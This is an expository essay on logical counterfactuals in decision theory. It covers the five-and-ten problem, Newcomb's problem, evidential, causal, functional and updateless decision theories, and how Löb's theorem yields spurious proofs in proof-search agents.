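# Logical counterfactuals in decision theory and how they depend on an agent's values

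## What is a logical counterfactual, and why would a decision maker need one?

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a given program produced an output that it does not in fact produce. Logical counterfactuals come up in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions, when the agent is itself a program inside the world it reasons about. A deterministic program has only one possible output on a given input, and its code determines that output. But to compare its options, the agent has to consider outputs it will never produce. Philosophers call any conditional with an impossible if-clause a counterpossible, and logical counterfactuals are one kind. Much of the work on their use in decisions comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, and from the discussion forum LessWrong.

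### The five-and-ten problem

The standard example is very small. A program A must take either 5 dollars or 10 dollars, and its utility U is the amount it takes. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the world of this problem as a second program, which runs A and returns the utility:

```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5,  return 5
```

A can read the code of both programs. This isn't paradoxical, because a program can contain a complete description of itself through a technique called quining. Clearly A should take the 10.

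Suppose A returns 10. Then "A returns 10" follows from A's code, so "A returns 5" is logically false, and no further fact about the world could make it true. But anyone who wants to explain why 10 was the better choice, including A, needs to know what taking 5 would have been worth. The material conditional, which is the "if-then" of mathematical logic, doesn't provide this, because it is false only when its if-part is true and its then-part is false. Since "A returns 5" is false, "if A returns 5, then U = 5" is true, but so are "if A returns 5, then U = 0" and "if A returns 5, then U = 1,000,000". None of these conditionals helps to compare the two amounts.

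An agent that ranks its actions by such conditionals can overvalue or undervalue an action. In the version on LessWrong's page *5 and 10*, the agent reasons that 10 dollars are worth more than 5, so it will never choose the 5. "I choose 5" is then false and implies any utility, however high, so the agent concludes that 5 is the best choice. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein's note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, describes the reverse case. There the agent takes the 5, which makes "if I take 10, then U = 1" vacuously true, and it takes the 5 because of this very conditional. Researchers call a proof of such a conditional a spurious proof.

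People have no trouble with the choice. Demski and Garrabrant imagine asking someone who is sure to take the 10 what would happen if they took the 5. The person might answer with something absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind!", and would still take the 10. A formal agent can instead take the 5, know that it will, and be unable to find its mistake because its predictions about taking the 10 are absurd. Demski and Garrabrant use the case because it leaves a puzzle about the consequences of actions even when the agent knows everything else about the world, not because they expect future machines to fail at choosing between banknotes.

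Someone outside the five-and-ten problem can seemingly avoid the puzzle by replacing A with a program that always returns 5 and running U, which gives 5. Demski and Garrabrant reply that this person has already divided the world into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole, and that making this division is most of the difficulty. The division is easy here because the code of U mentions A by name. An agent in a large physical world has no such label to identify itself by.

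### The meaning of "supposing"

Decision theorists broadly agree on the form of the rule an agent should follow: choose the action *a* with the highest expected U, supposing that A = *a*. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the expected utility of an action as

$$EU(a) = \sum_{j} P(a \hookrightarrow o_j;\, x)\; U(o_j)$$

Here the *o*ⱼ are the possible outcomes, *x* is what the agent has observed, and U(*o*ⱼ) is the utility of outcome *o*ⱼ. The term with the hooked arrow is the probability that *o*ⱼ would occur if the agent did *a*. The arrow stands for "supposing", and the study of logical counterfactuals is about what the arrow should mean.

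The formula alone does not settle this. Yudkowsky and Soares draw on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which shows that any agent whose preferences and judgements of likelihood satisfy certain axioms will maximise a sum of this form. The theorem leaves open what constraints the hypothetical probabilities must satisfy. Joyce concluded that rival decision theories share one account of value but differ over which beliefs an agent should use to evaluate its acts. Some later work on logical counterfactuals casts doubt on that division between values and beliefs.

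Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, restates the difficulty with a function. Let *f* be the agent's decision procedure and *x* the problem it faces, and suppose *f*(*x*) = *b*. To establish that *b* is best, the procedure must work out what would happen in the impossible case where *f*(*x*) = *c*. Topper adds that "What will happen if I choose *c*?", asked before the choice, and "What would have happened if I had chosen *c*?", asked after it, both come down to "What if *f*(*x*) = *c*?". Before the choice, however, the agent may not yet know that *f*(*x*) = *b*.

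### Logical uncertainty

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, such as the result of a computation one has not yet run, whereas empirical uncertainty concerns facts that logic leaves open, such as how a coin will land. The usual example of logical uncertainty, given on LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* page, is whether the googolth digit of pi is odd (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). A probability of one half seems right, even though the definition of pi already fixes the answer and we lack only the computing time to find it.

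Standard probability theory can't represent uncertainty about logical truths because it assumes logical omniscience, which means that every logical truth gets probability 1. A logically omniscient agent that knew its own code would be certain of its action before it began to deliberate. A more limited agent wouldn't have that certainty from the start, but it may still manage to predict its own action.

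Careless use of the material conditional is as harmful here as in the five-and-ten problem. An example on LessWrong involves a bet on the digit. Let Q be whichever answer about its parity is false. The bettor gives each answer probability one half, so Q has probability one half. But because Q is a logical falsehood, it implies everything, including that the bettor will win a billion dollars. The bet then seems to be worth at least 500 million dollars, which is absurd.

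Answering counterfactual questions is a different problem from handling logical uncertainty, although logical inductors, the best-developed method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, raised the hope that one theory would do both. Logical uncertainty about a digit ends when someone computes it and finds, say, that it is 7. One can still ask what would have happened to a bet if the digit had been 8, but probabilities for its true value no longer help, because 8 now has probability zero. An agent that has worked out its own action faces the same problem when it considers the actions it will not take.

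An ordinary counterfactual, such as "If the coin had landed tails, I would have lost", describes a coherent situation. Philosophers commonly evaluate it by considering the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the coin does land tails. No possible world satisfies the premise of a logical counterfactual. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the output of a decision function with the sum 6288 + 1048, which is 7336 in every possible world. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the need to reason about logical impossibilities rules out most existing accounts of counterfactuals.

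Yudkowsky and Soares find some reassurance in the fact that mathematicians reason comfortably about sentences such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", although either that sentence or its negation is probably a contradiction. This shows only that people can reason from a supposition that may, for all they know, be impossible. An agent with full knowledge of itself has to reason from one that it knows to be impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out, more persuasively, that an agent only needs to answer a narrow range of questions about how other things, especially predictions of its behaviour, would change with its output. It does not need a theory of every impossible supposition.

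### Newcomb's problem and four decision theories

Newcomb's problem is about predictions of behaviour. William Newcomb devised it and the philosopher Robert Nozick brought it to other philosophers' attention, according to *Newcomb's Problem* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and related subjects that no longer operates. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds 1,000 dollars. Box B is opaque and holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor, who is right 99% of the time, has already put the 1,000,000 dollars in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. The payoffs in dollars are as follows.

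| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only box B, whatever box B contains. Yet agents who take only box B nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while those who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. An agent's choice therefore depends on how it interprets "supposing" that it takes one box or both.

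**Evidential decision theory** reads it as "given the news that". An action's value is its conditional expectation, the utility the agent expects after adding "I take action *a*" to its beliefs by the ordinary rule for conditional probability. Taking only box B is evidence that the predictor foresaw it, so its value is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Taking both boxes has a value of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so the agent takes only box B.

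This reading fails for an agent that is certain of its own action. The probability of B given A is P(A and B) / P(A), and if the agent is sure that A will not happen, this is 0/0, which is undefined. The version in Yudkowsky and Soares ignores actions of probability zero, so an agent sure of taking both boxes takes both, whatever else it knows. If the agent is slightly uncertain, the fraction is defined but can still lead to a bad choice. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an agent that will take the better of two actions only if cosmic rays strike its hardware. Conditional on taking the better action, the agent has been damaged and would pay a good deal to have itself reset, so the better action may look worse. The conditional expectation is correct as a forecast, but it reflects what could lead the agent to take the action, and the agent wanted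 to know what the action would lead to.

**Causal decision theory** treats "supposing" as a physical intervention. Arbital's *Causal decision theories* describes the agent as imagining the universe exactly as it will be at the moment of action, changing only the physical act, and running the laws of physics forward. The contents of box B are already fixed, so the agent gives "full" the same probability *p* under both actions. Taking only box B is then worth 1,000,000*p* dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 dollars, which is more for every *p*. The agent therefore takes both boxes, as the predictor foresaw, and usually gets 1,000 dollars.

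In the five-and-ten problem, the causal reading correctly says that taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 10, if we are given a causal model in which A's action is a single adjustable part. Soares and Fallenstein object that nobody has said how to get such a model from an accurate description of the agent. That description would include transistors but no separate item called "the action".

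**Functional decision theory** has the agent suppose different outputs of the mathematical function its decision process computes, rather than different physical acts. The agent asks which output would have the best results, letting everything that subjunctively depends on that output vary with it. Two processes are subjunctively dependent when they run the same computation, so that if one's output were different, the other's would be too. For example, two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are subjunctively dependent when they work out the same sum, though neither acts on the other. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the same is true of an agent and a good predictor's model of it. An agent following their theory therefore values taking only box B at 990,000 and taking both boxes at 11,000, so it takes only box B.

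The evidential theory gives the same numbers here, but the two theories disagree in other cases. Suppose a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, and so of cancer. A functional agent smokes, because the lesion does not compute the agent's decision function, so the choice does not affect whether the lesion is there.

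**Updateless decision theory**, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, also considers what would happen if the agent's algorithm gave a different output. It differs in having the agent choose a policy using its earlier beliefs, without updating them on what it has since observed. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, and the agent takes the action assigned to its actual observation.

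A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows the difference this makes. The predictor puts a million dollars in box B if she expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. An evidential or causal agent that sees a full box B takes both boxes, since the million is already there, so it will rarely see a full box B. An updateless agent compares policies before looking, finds that the policy of leaving box A behind usually comes with a full box B, and follows that policy even though it can see the 1,000 dollars it is giving up. The version of functional decision theory that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer also chooses among policies, so it is closely related to the updateless approach. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the updateless approach works only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, which an agent smaller than its world cannot do.

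Both theories need an account of logical supposition, which their proponents do not yet have. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for functional decision theory takes as input a graph of how changing one logical fact affects everything else. They call discovering such structure perhaps the theory's largest open problem, but they consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, since people manage to think about how others predict them. Three years earlier, Soares and Fallenstein were less confident. They asked which laws of logic fail when an algorithm outputs something other than its actual output, and how that failure affects other algorithms, but they were not sure these questions were meaningful.

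The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that the supposition needs to be impossible. In a review of functional decision theory, he asks why the agent could not suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is a contingent claim because some possible agents do choose A. Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued that a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function, fails in Newcomb's problem. The predictor has studied the function the agent actually uses, so the agent must also imagine that everyone who predicts the actual function predicts as though it behaved like the substitute. This brings back the impossible supposition. Their argument seems right wherever something else in the world already contains the agent's actual code. It has less force in the five-and-ten problem, where nothing else contains that code and a substitute program gives the correct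 answer at once.

### Provability and Löb's theorem

One natural way to interpret "supposing that A returns 5" is to ask what someone could prove from it. The proofs are formal, usually in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms state the basic facts about adding and multiplying, and they include induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and *n* + 1 has it whenever *n* does, then every number has it. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A statement is provable if it is the last one in such a list.

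Peano arithmetic can express facts about its own proofs. Statements and proofs are strings of symbols. Logicians can code these strings as numbers, so "there is a proof of S" becomes a claim about numbers, written □S. In the same way, Peano arithmetic can express claims about the output of a program, including one that searches for proofs.

One would like the system to prove □S → S ("if there is a proof of S, then S is true") for every sentence S, since this only expresses confidence in its own proofs. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that it cannot do so if it is consistent. In plain words, if a system such as Peano arithmetic proves that a proof of S would make S true, then it proves S. In symbols, with ⊢ for "Peano arithmetic proves":

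$$\text{if } \vdash \Box S \to S, \text{ then } \vdash S$$

For example, S could be "0 = 1". A consistent system does not prove that 0 = 1, so it cannot prove "if there is a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Arbital's *Löb's theorem* describes this as a problem of self-trust.

The proof resembles a well-known trick for "proving" that Santa Claus exists by way of the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a textbook by Schwarz, sets out the argument in full with "provable" in place of "true". Shortened, it runs like this:

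1. Gödel's methods yield a sentence C that is provably equivalent to "if C is provable, then S".
2. Suppose there is a proof of C. From it one can construct a proof of "if C is provable, then S" and also a proof that C is provable, and the two together give a proof of S. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □C → □S.
3. By assumption it also proves □S → S. It therefore proves □C → S.
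4. But □C → S is equivalent to C. So the system proves C, hence proves □C, and with step 3 proves S.

In 1952, the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Löb answered with his theorem, which implies that it is.

Researchers on artificial agents often cite this theorem. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to the theorem, gives his short explanation: the theorem illustrates the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. For most sentences about numbers, finding a proof doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. But when a program acts on the proofs it finds, a proof about its output can change what it outputs.

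## What must logical counterfactuals do for a decision theory?

The cases in which existing decision theories go wrong are a fairly good guide to what logical counterfactuals have to achieve. They point to five requirements:

1. They give a definite, non-trivial answer about actions the agent does not take.
2. For the action the agent does take, they give what actually happens.
3. They change the outputs of copies and accurate predictors of the agent along with its own output.
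4. They leave unrelated facts alone.
5. An agent with limited computing power can compute them or learn them.

Most of the difficulty comes from trying to change the copies and predictors without changing anything else.

### Actions taken and not taken

Conditional expectation is undefined for an action the agent is certain not to take, and under the material conditional such an action implies every possible result. The problem with the material conditional also affects reasoning about other programs. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, consider a program that always outputs Low, in a world where High, Med and Low lead to results worth 3, 2 and 1. Because "The program outputs Med" is false, it implies that the result is 3 just as validly as it implies that the result is 2. A procedure that searches for such implications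 and happens to consider Med before High will pick Med as the best action.

The answers must also be probabilities, because the expected utility formula multiplies them by utilities. Schwarz has doubted that impossible suppositions can yield probabilities. If someone supposes "A and not A" and gives it probability 1, then A and not-A each get probability 1, although the two should add up to 1. Kocurek replies in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that "not" may behave strangely inside the agent's supposition but keeps its ordinary meaning when the theorist states the laws of probability. In that ordinary sense, A still either holds in the supposed situation or fails to hold in it. This reply seems to rescue the laws of probability, but it doesn't determine which probabilities to use.

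Causal decision theory violates the requirement about the action actually taken. Levinstein and Soares (2020) show this in *Cheating Death in Damascus* with a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already chosen a city, Damascus or Aleppo, by predicting where she will be, and his predictions are perfect. She dies if they are in the same city, and surviving is worth $1,000 to her. She can stay, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1 for a truly random coin and let it choose the city. Without the coin she is certain to die. Death can foresee that she will buy the coin but not how it will land, so buying it gives her a half chance of surviving and is worth $500 − $1 = $499.

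Let *p* be her probability that Death is in Damascus. A causal agent treats his location as fixed, so staying is worth 1,000(1 − *p*) and going to Aleppo is worth 1,000*p*. One of these is always at least 500, which is more than the coin's 499, so she declines the coin and dies. Longer deliberation doesn't save her. As she leans towards staying, *p* rises and Aleppo looks better, until she settles where each city seems to be worth 500, and she still declines the coin.

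Her mistake is about the action she takes. If she stays, staying is worth 0, and she knows enough to see this. If her counterfactual for her actual action had to match the facts, she could not end up staying, because she would value staying at 0 and the coin at 499. She could not end up going to Aleppo either, for the same reason. Buying the coin is the only choice consistent with her own valuations. Causal decision theorists often say of such cases that whichever city she picks, the other one would have saved her. Even if they are right about the other city, that does not justify the wrong value for the city she is in.

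### Copies and predictors

The requirement about copies comes from a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal agent gives the other program some fixed probability *p* of cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1, so the agent defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1 when it could have had 2. The agent's reasoning includes situations in which the same program gives two different outputs on the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares find the same flaw in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. A causal agent that has taken both boxes and received $1,000 believes it would have received nothing by taking only one, which could happen only if the perfect predictor had made a mistake.

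Many decision theorists reject this requirement. They hold that defecting against one's own copy is rational because, whatever the copy does, the agent does better by defecting. Soares and Fallenstein agree that a programmer who can rewrite one of the programs after the copying should make it defect. But they think an agent that is certain its opponent will act identically does better by cooperating.

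Functional decision theory builds the requirement into its definition through subjunctive dependence, the relation between processes that run the same computation. Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her notes depend on its output both causally and subjunctively. Subjunctive dependence can also hold without a shared cause, since two species on opposite sides of the universe could each invent arithmetic and build calculators that agree. Coincidence isn't enough, however. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink, making the Paris one green wouldn't have changed the colour of the other. When an agent following functional decision theory imagines a different output, it is supposed to imagine changes in "all and only" the things that subjunctively depend on that output.

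Running the same computation is a clear enough test for an exact copy, but it is much less clear for a predictor. Levinstein and Soares suggest that Death may own an appointment book that lists where everyone will be. He would then run nothing like the agent's decision procedure, but they hold that the entry in the book still depends on that procedure, as long as the agent considers the book a reliable predictor. But if 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the predictor looks only at eye colour, they hold that a blue-eyed functional agent who knows this sees no dependence and takes both boxes.

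We can't explain the difference by saying that the book would have had a different entry if the agent had decided otherwise, while her eyes would still have been blue. The claim about the book is itself a logical counterfactual, and we are trying to explain which logical counterfactuals are true.

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) builds an objection on such cases. MacAskill points out that a predictor could rely on the agent's nationality or past choices, and needs only to do better than chance to create a Newcomb problem. He also describes a gradual series of cases. At one end, a physical process without any intelligence makes people inclined to take one box and also puts money in the box. At the other, a true predictor puts the money there. Functional decision theory has to switch its advice somewhere in between, although neighbouring cases barely differ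 physically. MacAskill concludes that the theory is a "promissory note" until someone gives an account of the dependence.

The theory's proponents concede much of this. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They say only that the narrower task of working out how predictions would change with the agent's output "may be easier". Levinstein and Soares add that there is also no full theory of functional similarity, which they need for predictors that only approximate the agent. They think the right dependencies are clear in all the problems they discuss, and that any correct theory will make exact copies change together. That is plausible for their problems, which specify how reliable the predictor is and often how she works, but an agent that has to discover this for itself has much less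 information to work from.

### Unrelated facts and limited computing power

An agent could easily handle copies and predictors if it could change its beliefs about anything that correlates with its action. Evidential decision theory does this, but Soares and Fallenstein show how someone could exploit it. In their example, an artificial agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who is known to be honest, and who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. She sends the agent a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The message explains all of this.

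Given the message, paying means no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means a scandal and a loss of $150 million, so an evidential agent pays. But paying does not affect whether there is a scandal. Before any message arrives, an agent that would pay has an expected loss of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million dollars, compared with 0.6 million for an agent that would refuse.

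Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version in which the bad news is a termite infestation. The correct supposition has to change whether the blackmailer sends the letter, but not whether there are termites. A functional agent that has termites and has refused to pay thinks that if it had been an agent that pays, the blackmailer would have foreseen this and sent no letter, but the termites would still be there. A causal agent also refuses, but it thinks that the letter would have come anyway and that a faultless predictor would have been wrong.

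Correct counterfactuals are also useless to an agent that can't work them out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the twin's code might be so scrambled that the agent can't recognise it in the time available. The two programs still always make the same choice, so the agent should cooperate, but it has no way to know this. No program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two compute the same function. Such a program could also decide whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

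Soares and Fallenstein accept this limit when they define the best action by a search for proofs. Their definition needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any program stops, and they consider this forgivable in a definition that nobody intends to run. An actual agent needs at least an approximation. Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn through ordinary machine learning which dependencies bring them the most utility in typical situations. Such training might produce good choices, but it rewards an agent for the choices its counterfactuals lead to, and two sets of counterfactuals can lead to the same choice while differing about the actions not taken.

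### The graphical attempt

Causal decision theory already has a well-developed method for changing one thing while leaving others alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents the world as a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from causes to effects. To intervene on a variable, one cuts the arrows that lead into it and sets its value. One then recalculates the variables downstream, while all the others keep their old probabilities.

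Soares and Fallenstein try to extend this method to logical facts. For the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, they draw a node for the agent's algorithm, with one arrow to the agent's action and another to the opponent's action. Both actions have arrows to the agent's utility. For each possible action, the procedure sets the algorithm node to that action, passes the change along the arrows, and records the expected utility. Setting the node to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate, which gives a utility of 2. Setting it to "defect" makes both defect, which gives 1, so the agent cooperates.

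The graph can also represent a less reliable copy, such as an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The opponent's action then has a second arrow leading into it, from a random variable that determines whether it matches the agent's. Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent still cooperates. With these payoffs, it should cooperate whenever the opponent matches it more than 75% of the time. The method takes the arrow from the algorithm to the opponent as given, but without that arrow the agent would again compare 2*p* with 2*p* + 1 and defect.

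Soares and Fallenstein see two obstacles to drawing the graph. The first is that someone must identify the algorithms in the world, because a physical description doesn't label them, just as it doesn't label the agent's action. The opponent's program may be in a different programming language, or its author may have disguised it, and the method contains no test for whether it belongs under the same node as the agent's. The second is that many algorithms are related to the agent's without being copies. A program with the instruction "do what the agent does 80% of the time" refers to the agent's algorithm, so it clearly changes when that algorithm does. Another player might rely on a rough model of the agent that never refers to the algorithm, and Soares and Fallenstein have no rule for how a change should spread to that player's node.

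Yudkowsky and Soares's formula also takes its graph as given. They would have liked an operator that takes any logical sentence and revises the agent's probabilities to represent a situation in which the sentence is true. They don't know how to define one, and they are unsure whether Pearl's framework can represent logical dependencies satisfactorily.

MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which systems belong under one node. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The same physical process computes the negative of each sum if the calculator's users read the minus sign as we do, but computes the same sums as ours in a different notation if they read it as marking a positive number.

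Perhaps the notation doesn't matter, because anybody who knows how the two displays correspond can work out one from the other. This is probably right for the two calculators, but it makes the test very permissive, since a sufficiently complicated translation can match a great many physical processes to the same algorithm. MacAskill gives the example of some part of the US economy whose workings happen to correspond to the agent's algorithm. Under a lenient test, if the agent decided differently, that part of the economy would be different too, even though it has nothing to do with the decision. A strict test would avoid this but miss disguised copies of the algorithm.

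### Supposing that 2 + 2 = 5

The effects of a supposition are hard to confine, even when it concerns a single fact of arithmetic. Peano arithmetic defines addition by two rules. Adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged, and raising the second number by one raises the sum by one. Suppose that 2 + 2 = 5. By the second rule, 2 + 3 = 6, 2 + 4 = 7, and so on. The rule also works backwards, so 2 + 1 = 4 and 2 + 0 = 3. But the first rule gives 2 + 0 = 2. If we keep both rules, then 2 = 3, so 0 = 1, and every number equals every other.

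We could give up the first rule to avoid the contradiction. If we keep the second, and also the law that the order of the numbers doesn't matter, then 2 + 3 = 6 gives 3 + 2 = 6, which gives 3 + 3 = 7, 3 + 4 = 8 and the rest of that row. The same reasoning applies to every other row, so every sum is one too high. This system is consistent, but we wanted to change only one sum, and now 6288 + 1048 is 7337 and a million dollars plus a thousand dollars is $1,001,001.

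The remaining option is to change only the value of 2 + 2, which is the most local change possible. The second rule then fails on both sides of 2 + 2. Going from 2 + 1 to 2 + 2 raises the sum from 3 to 5, and going on to 2 + 3 leaves it at 5. Anyone who applies the rule there gets the contradiction back.

The output of a program raises the same problem. Each step of its run follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, so a different output would require a different step or different rules. The same rules govern every other program, including the one that counts the money in the boxes. An intervention in a causal graph can break the link between a coin and whatever made it land heads while the laws of physics hold everywhere else, but no link in a proof can be broken this way.

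MacAskill imagines that in the closest world where 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, the laws of nature are radically unlike ours, there are no atoms or electrons, and nothing has value. A functional agent would then be comparing worthless worlds. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, liken their hypotheticals to temporary notes on scratch paper, which may leave out nearly everything, rather than to complete worlds. An agent may write "suppose my program takes both boxes" on such a note without working out what happens to electrons. But the note must mention the predictor, and we need a reason to include her and leave out the electrons.

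### Two possible remedies

A toy version of Newcomb's problem makes it easier to test ways of limiting the change. Suppose a program adds the numbers from 1 to 100, one after another. The program takes only box B if the total is even, and both boxes if the total is odd. The total is 5,050, so the program takes only box B. The predictor uses the shortcut 100 × 101 ÷ 2 instead of running the program. She also gets 5,050, so she fills box B. If the program had taken both boxes, a good predictor would have foreseen it, so we want the answer that box B would have been empty.

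**One proposal is to alter only what derives from the changed fact.** It treats mathematical facts as a graph, with arrows from each fact to the facts that hold because of it. For example, 17 is prime because no smaller number except 1 divides it. If 2 did divide 17, then 17 would not be prime, but 2 + 2 would still be 4. If an altered fact and an unaltered one seem to contradict each other, the proposal also gives up the conditional that connects them, so that no contradiction follows. Kocurek surveys related accounts in which philosophers extend causal models to include facts that could not have been otherwise.

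This remedy gives the wrong answer in the toy problem. The predictor calculates her result with a multiplication and a division, without using the program's long addition. Changing the program's total therefore leaves her result at 5,050 and box B full. As in the causal agent's mistaken reasoning, taking both boxes then seems to yield $1,001,000.

We could add a node for "the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100" and place both calculations below it. But nothing in arithmetic makes that node the source of the others, and whoever adds it has already decided that the two methods count as one computation. It is also unclear which other calculations belong below it. The predictor's shortcut amounts to 50 × 101, and a shopkeeper somewhere may be doing the same multiplication to bill a customer for fifty chairs at $101 each. The counterfactual must change the predictor's result without changing the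 shopkeeper's.

**One approach to counterfactuals lets an agent suppose anything that it doesn't yet know to be false.** Someone who hasn't looked for factors of 3871 can suppose that it is prime and draw conclusions from that. Contradictions cause no trouble because the reasoner gives up a supposition on discovering that it is false, as this person would on noticing that 3871 is 7 × 553.

This remedy works well even though the predictor runs different code. Before the program finishes adding, an agent that knows the shortcut always gives the right total can suppose that the total is odd and conclude that the predictor's result is odd too, and that box B is empty. An agent that doesn't know how the two methods are related may miss this, but it can find the connection by learning some mathematics.

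Once the agent works out 50 × 101 for itself, it knows that the total is even and that it will take only box B, so it can no longer say what would happen if it took both. Perhaps it doesn't need to, if it has already compared its options. Kocurek similarly argues that an agent needs counterpossibles only if it is certain which function represents its decision process. Otherwise, a contingent supposition like the one Schwarz proposed is enough. Kocurek says few people know their own decision procedure, but he accepts that artificial agents may have access to their own source code, and functional decision theory was developed for such agents.

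Relying on ignorance also fails in the blackmail case, even for an agent that has not yet decided. The agent can't rule out that it will pay. The message and the supposition that it pays together logically imply that there is no scandal, so paying looks cheaper and the agent hands over $100 million. The remedy based on derivation avoids this mistake because the scandal does not derive from the agent's output.

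## Can proofs supply the counterfactuals?

A material conditional with a false if-part is always true, but an agent may not be able to prove it. The simplest formal proposal for logical counterfactuals relies on this difference between truth and provability. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes an agent program A that can read its own code and the code of the world program U. The agent searches formal proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "A = *a* implies U = *u*", then takes the action whose theorem has the highest *u*. It doesn't have to be given a causal graph or told which part of the world is its own action.

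### Newcomb's problem as a program

The method works on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs the agent's own code. Output 1 means taking only box B, and output 2 means taking both boxes:

```
U():
    if A() = 1, put 1,000,000 in box B; otherwise put 0
    if A() = 1, return the contents of box B
    if A() = 2, return the contents of box B + 1,000
```

The first line represents the predictor, and the other two represent the agent's choice. If A = 1, box B is full and U = 1,000,000. If A = 2, box B is empty and U = 1,000. The proofs of these two statements are short and use only the code of U, so the agent finds them and takes only box B. The supposition applies everywhere A occurs, so the prediction changes along with the choice.

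If the predictor runs a rewritten version of A that Peano arithmetic can prove equivalent to A, the agent can first prove the equivalence and then prove the same two theorems. This handles some of the disguised copies that the graphical method could not identify.

Since the agent takes only box B, "A = 2" is false and implies every utility, yet the agent never finds a proof that taking both boxes yields a billion dollars. Suppose Peano arithmetic proved some result of A = 2 other than 1,000. It would then have proved two incompatible results of the same action, so it could prove that A ≠ 2. We assume it proves only truths, so A would return 1, and the agent could prove no utility above 1,000,000 for that action. But from A ≠ 2 the agent could prove, in a few more lines, that A = 2 implies U = 1,000,000,000. If the length limit left room for those lines, the agent would act on this theorem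 and return 2, contrary to what Peano arithmetic had proved. So the agent can't find a proof that A = 2 has any result other than 1,000.

The agent can't use this argument to predict itself. It would have to assume that Peano arithmetic never proves a contradiction, and by Löb's theorem a consistent system can't prove this about itself. The agent therefore compares its options without discovering that all but one of them are impossible.

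### How an agent comes to take the 5

The length limit is a weakness. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (UDT is updateless decision theory), objects that the limit is an arbitrary constant that nobody can derive from the world program. Without a limit, the agent could stop at the first theorem it finds about each action, but that theorem's proof may be spurious.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) derives the failure for the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the agent knows the order in which it searches for proofs, and this order puts any proof that taking the 10 yields 0 before any proof that it yields something else. Let S be the sentence "A takes the 5".

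1. Peano arithmetic proves from the code of U that taking the 5 yields 5, and the agent finds this proof.
2. Assume, for the sake of argument, that S is provable.
3. A program has only one output, so Peano arithmetic also proves that A does not take the 10.
4. "A takes the 10" is then provably false, so Peano arithmetic proves "if A takes the 10, then U = 0".
5. Because of the search order, the agent finds this proof before the honest proof that taking the 10 yields 10, and it looks no further.
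6. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5, so S is true.
7. Peano arithmetic can carry out steps 2 to 6 itself, because they use only the agent's code and facts about proofs. It therefore proves "if S is provable, then S".
8. By Löb's theorem, it proves S.

In symbols, steps 7 and 8 are

$$\vdash \Box(A = 5) \to A = 5, \quad\text{so}\quad \vdash A = 5$$

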